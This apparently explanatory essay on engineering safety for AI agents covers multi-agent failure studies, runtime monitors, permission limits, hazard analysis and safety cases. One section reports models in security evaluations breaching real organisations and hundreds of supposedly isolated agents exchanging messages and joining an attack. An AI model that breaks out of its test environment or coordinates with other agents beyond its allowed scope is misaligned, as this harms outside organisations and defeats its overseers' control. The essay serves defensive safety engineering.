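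The failure rates are probably out of date, because they come from models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The shares are also approximate, because a model labelled most of the runs, and *MAESTRO* (2026) found that different model judges can disagree about why the same run failed. It also found that failed runs often finish without any error signal, so engineers can't rely on crashes to find them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) objects that an engineer can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 types to expect.

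A list of errors in failed runs doesn't show which errors matter, since successful runs may contain the same ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares 3,211 failed debates with 500 successful ones. In each debate, several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds.

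| Error | Share of successful debates | Share of failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Reaching agreement | 51% | 93% |
| Recovering from a mistake | 37% | 94% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, and 91% of the successful ones contained at least one error of some kind. The failed debates differed in how the agents dealt with their mistakes. The majority was wrong at the start of about 61% of debates, and the agents corrected themselves in only about a third of those. When the majority was right at the start, it stayed right nine times out of ten.

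The last row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover from something. This problem remains even though the labelling procedure for the successful debates hid the outcome. The objection applies less to the difference in coordination errors.

Increasing the number of agents from three to seven led to fewer reasoning errors but didn't significantly reduce the overall failure rate, partly because larger groups more often overruled a member who was right. On two sets of questions that require several facts, letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%. Pitre and colleagues used open-weight models in debates, so the results may not apply to agents that write software or share files.

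### Evaluations that reached real organisations

In July 2026, two companies' security evaluations turned out to have affected systems outside the tests. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). The break-in at Hugging Face earlier that month also began in an OpenAI evaluation. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

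An evaluation of this type combines a model, security tools, practice targets, a scoring program and a barrier around the whole environment. Developers can check separately that the tools work, the targets are solvable and the scoring is right. But the evaluation is safe only if nothing the model does with those tools can reach a system outside the environment. To check that, someone has to run an equally capable model in the environment exactly as configured and watch for outside connections. The incidents show that nobody had established that the configurations in use met this condition.

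These cases differ from Mars Polar Lander because one part, the environment, was clearly at fault. Testing the barrier alone might have exposed the problem. But whether the barrier is strong enough depends on the model inside, since one that holds a weak model for months may not hold a stronger one. Testing one agent alone also can't show what 1,200 agents will do once they can share what they find.

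### Limiting what a system may do

The most direct protection is to make harmful actions impossible. If the email agent has no permission to delete messages, its owner doesn't need to understand the model to know that it can't empty the inbox. *Security Mindset* recommends dividing complex systems into compartments, with as few points as possible where one part has to trust another, so that people can reason about each compartment independently. This is the opinion of one security specialist with more than twenty years' experience.

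Permissions can interact too. An agent that can read private files and send email can leak the files, although either permission alone would be harmless. With 20 tools, there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls. Setting limits therefore requires a good understanding of everything the model can reach, though not of the model itself. The limits must also work as intended, which the barriers in the July evaluations did not. They also make the agent less useful, because an assistant that can't send email can't reply to messages by email.

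### Monitoring a running system

A monitor checks the system while it runs and intervenes when something looks wrong. In the Simplex architecture, developed for conventional control software, a complex controller normally runs the machine. A monitor switches control to a simpler, verified controller if the machine approaches a limit. Engineers need to trust only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller.

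A monitor works if it can measure the danger, has enough time to act and has something safe to switch to. A vehicle can often slow down and stop. Stopping the email agent may itself do harm, for example if it has cancelled one hotel booking and not yet made the other. An email to the wrong person can't be recalled, so the monitor has to check each message before the agent sends it.

Pitre and colleagues measured how well a program could predict problems in a debate between agents one round ahead, using only patterns in the agents' answers, such as disagreement and changed answers. For agreement reached too early, the program caught 69% of cases, and 60% of its warnings were right. A rule that warned whenever the agents' answers differed caught 97% of cases, but only 45% of its warnings were right. They did not test whether acting on a warning would have prevented the problem.

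In an example from Mirto and colleagues, an agent advising on an industrial motor makes 25 recommendations, two of them unsafe. With so few observations, the long-run rate of unsafe advice could be anywhere from about 2% to 25%, even if the recommendations were independent, which they probably aren't. They conclude that a monitor should block any single action that breaks a firm limit, whatever the average rate, and that engineers should use rates to decide when to re-examine the system. Someone still has to know the limit. A monitor can easily check whether a payment exceeds €50, but recognising misleading advice is about as hard as giving good advice.

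### Hazard analysis

Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions before they happen. Applied to Mars Polar Lander, it would go roughly as follows.

1. Name the hazard: the lander hits the ground too fast.
2. Draw the controls: the software commands the engines, using information that includes the signals from the legs.
3. Ask how each command could be unsafe, for instance if the controller omits it, gives it when it is dangerous, gives it too early or too late, or continues it for the wrong length of time. Stopping the engines too early would be fatal.
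4. Ask what could lead the controller to do that. The software might believe that the lander had touched down when it hadn't, so what else can trigger the leg sensors?

The people who had tested the legs could have answered the last question. But the analysis looks easy in hindsight, and it doesn't prove that a team using STPA in the 1990s would have asked that question.

An analyst can complete the first three steps for a learned system without understanding the network. For example, sending a private file to the wrong person is unsafe whatever led the email agent to do it. The fourth step is much harder because the analyst can think of some causes, such as an outdated address or a stranger's instructions, but can't list every input that would lead the model to the same action. A team can respond by enforcing the constraint outside the model, for example by allowing files to go only to saved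 contacts.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It divides a main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. A very short one for the email agent might look like this:

```
Claim: the agent will not send private files to strangers
  1. It can email files only to saved contacts
     Evidence: tests of the mail server's rule
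  2. Every saved contact is someone the owner trusts
     Evidence: the owner's monthly review of the list
  3. No other tool can send files
     Evidence: a list of the tools and their permissions
```

Reviewers then look for reasons the argument might fail, called defeaters. If calendar invitations can carry attachments, claim 3 is false, even though the mail server and the calendar both work as designed. Writing the argument down makes a defeater easier to notice, but somebody still has to think of it.

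All three claims concern limits around the model, so none requires an explanation of its weights. A developer who wanted to let the agent send files to anyone would need a different claim, such as "the model recognises private files". The evidence for that claim would have to come from tests or a partial account of the network, and the safety case could be no stronger than that evidence. Mirto and colleagues found no safety-case work among the 47 papers mainly about multi-agent systems, although their classification rules may have placed some of it under regulation.

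A safety case also has to change with the system. Mirto and colleagues recommend stating in advance which changes invalidate old evidence. For Mars Polar Lander, correcting the sensor wiring should have invalidated the earlier leg test. For the email agent, adding a tool would reopen claim 3, and updating the model would reopen any claim based on tests of the old version.
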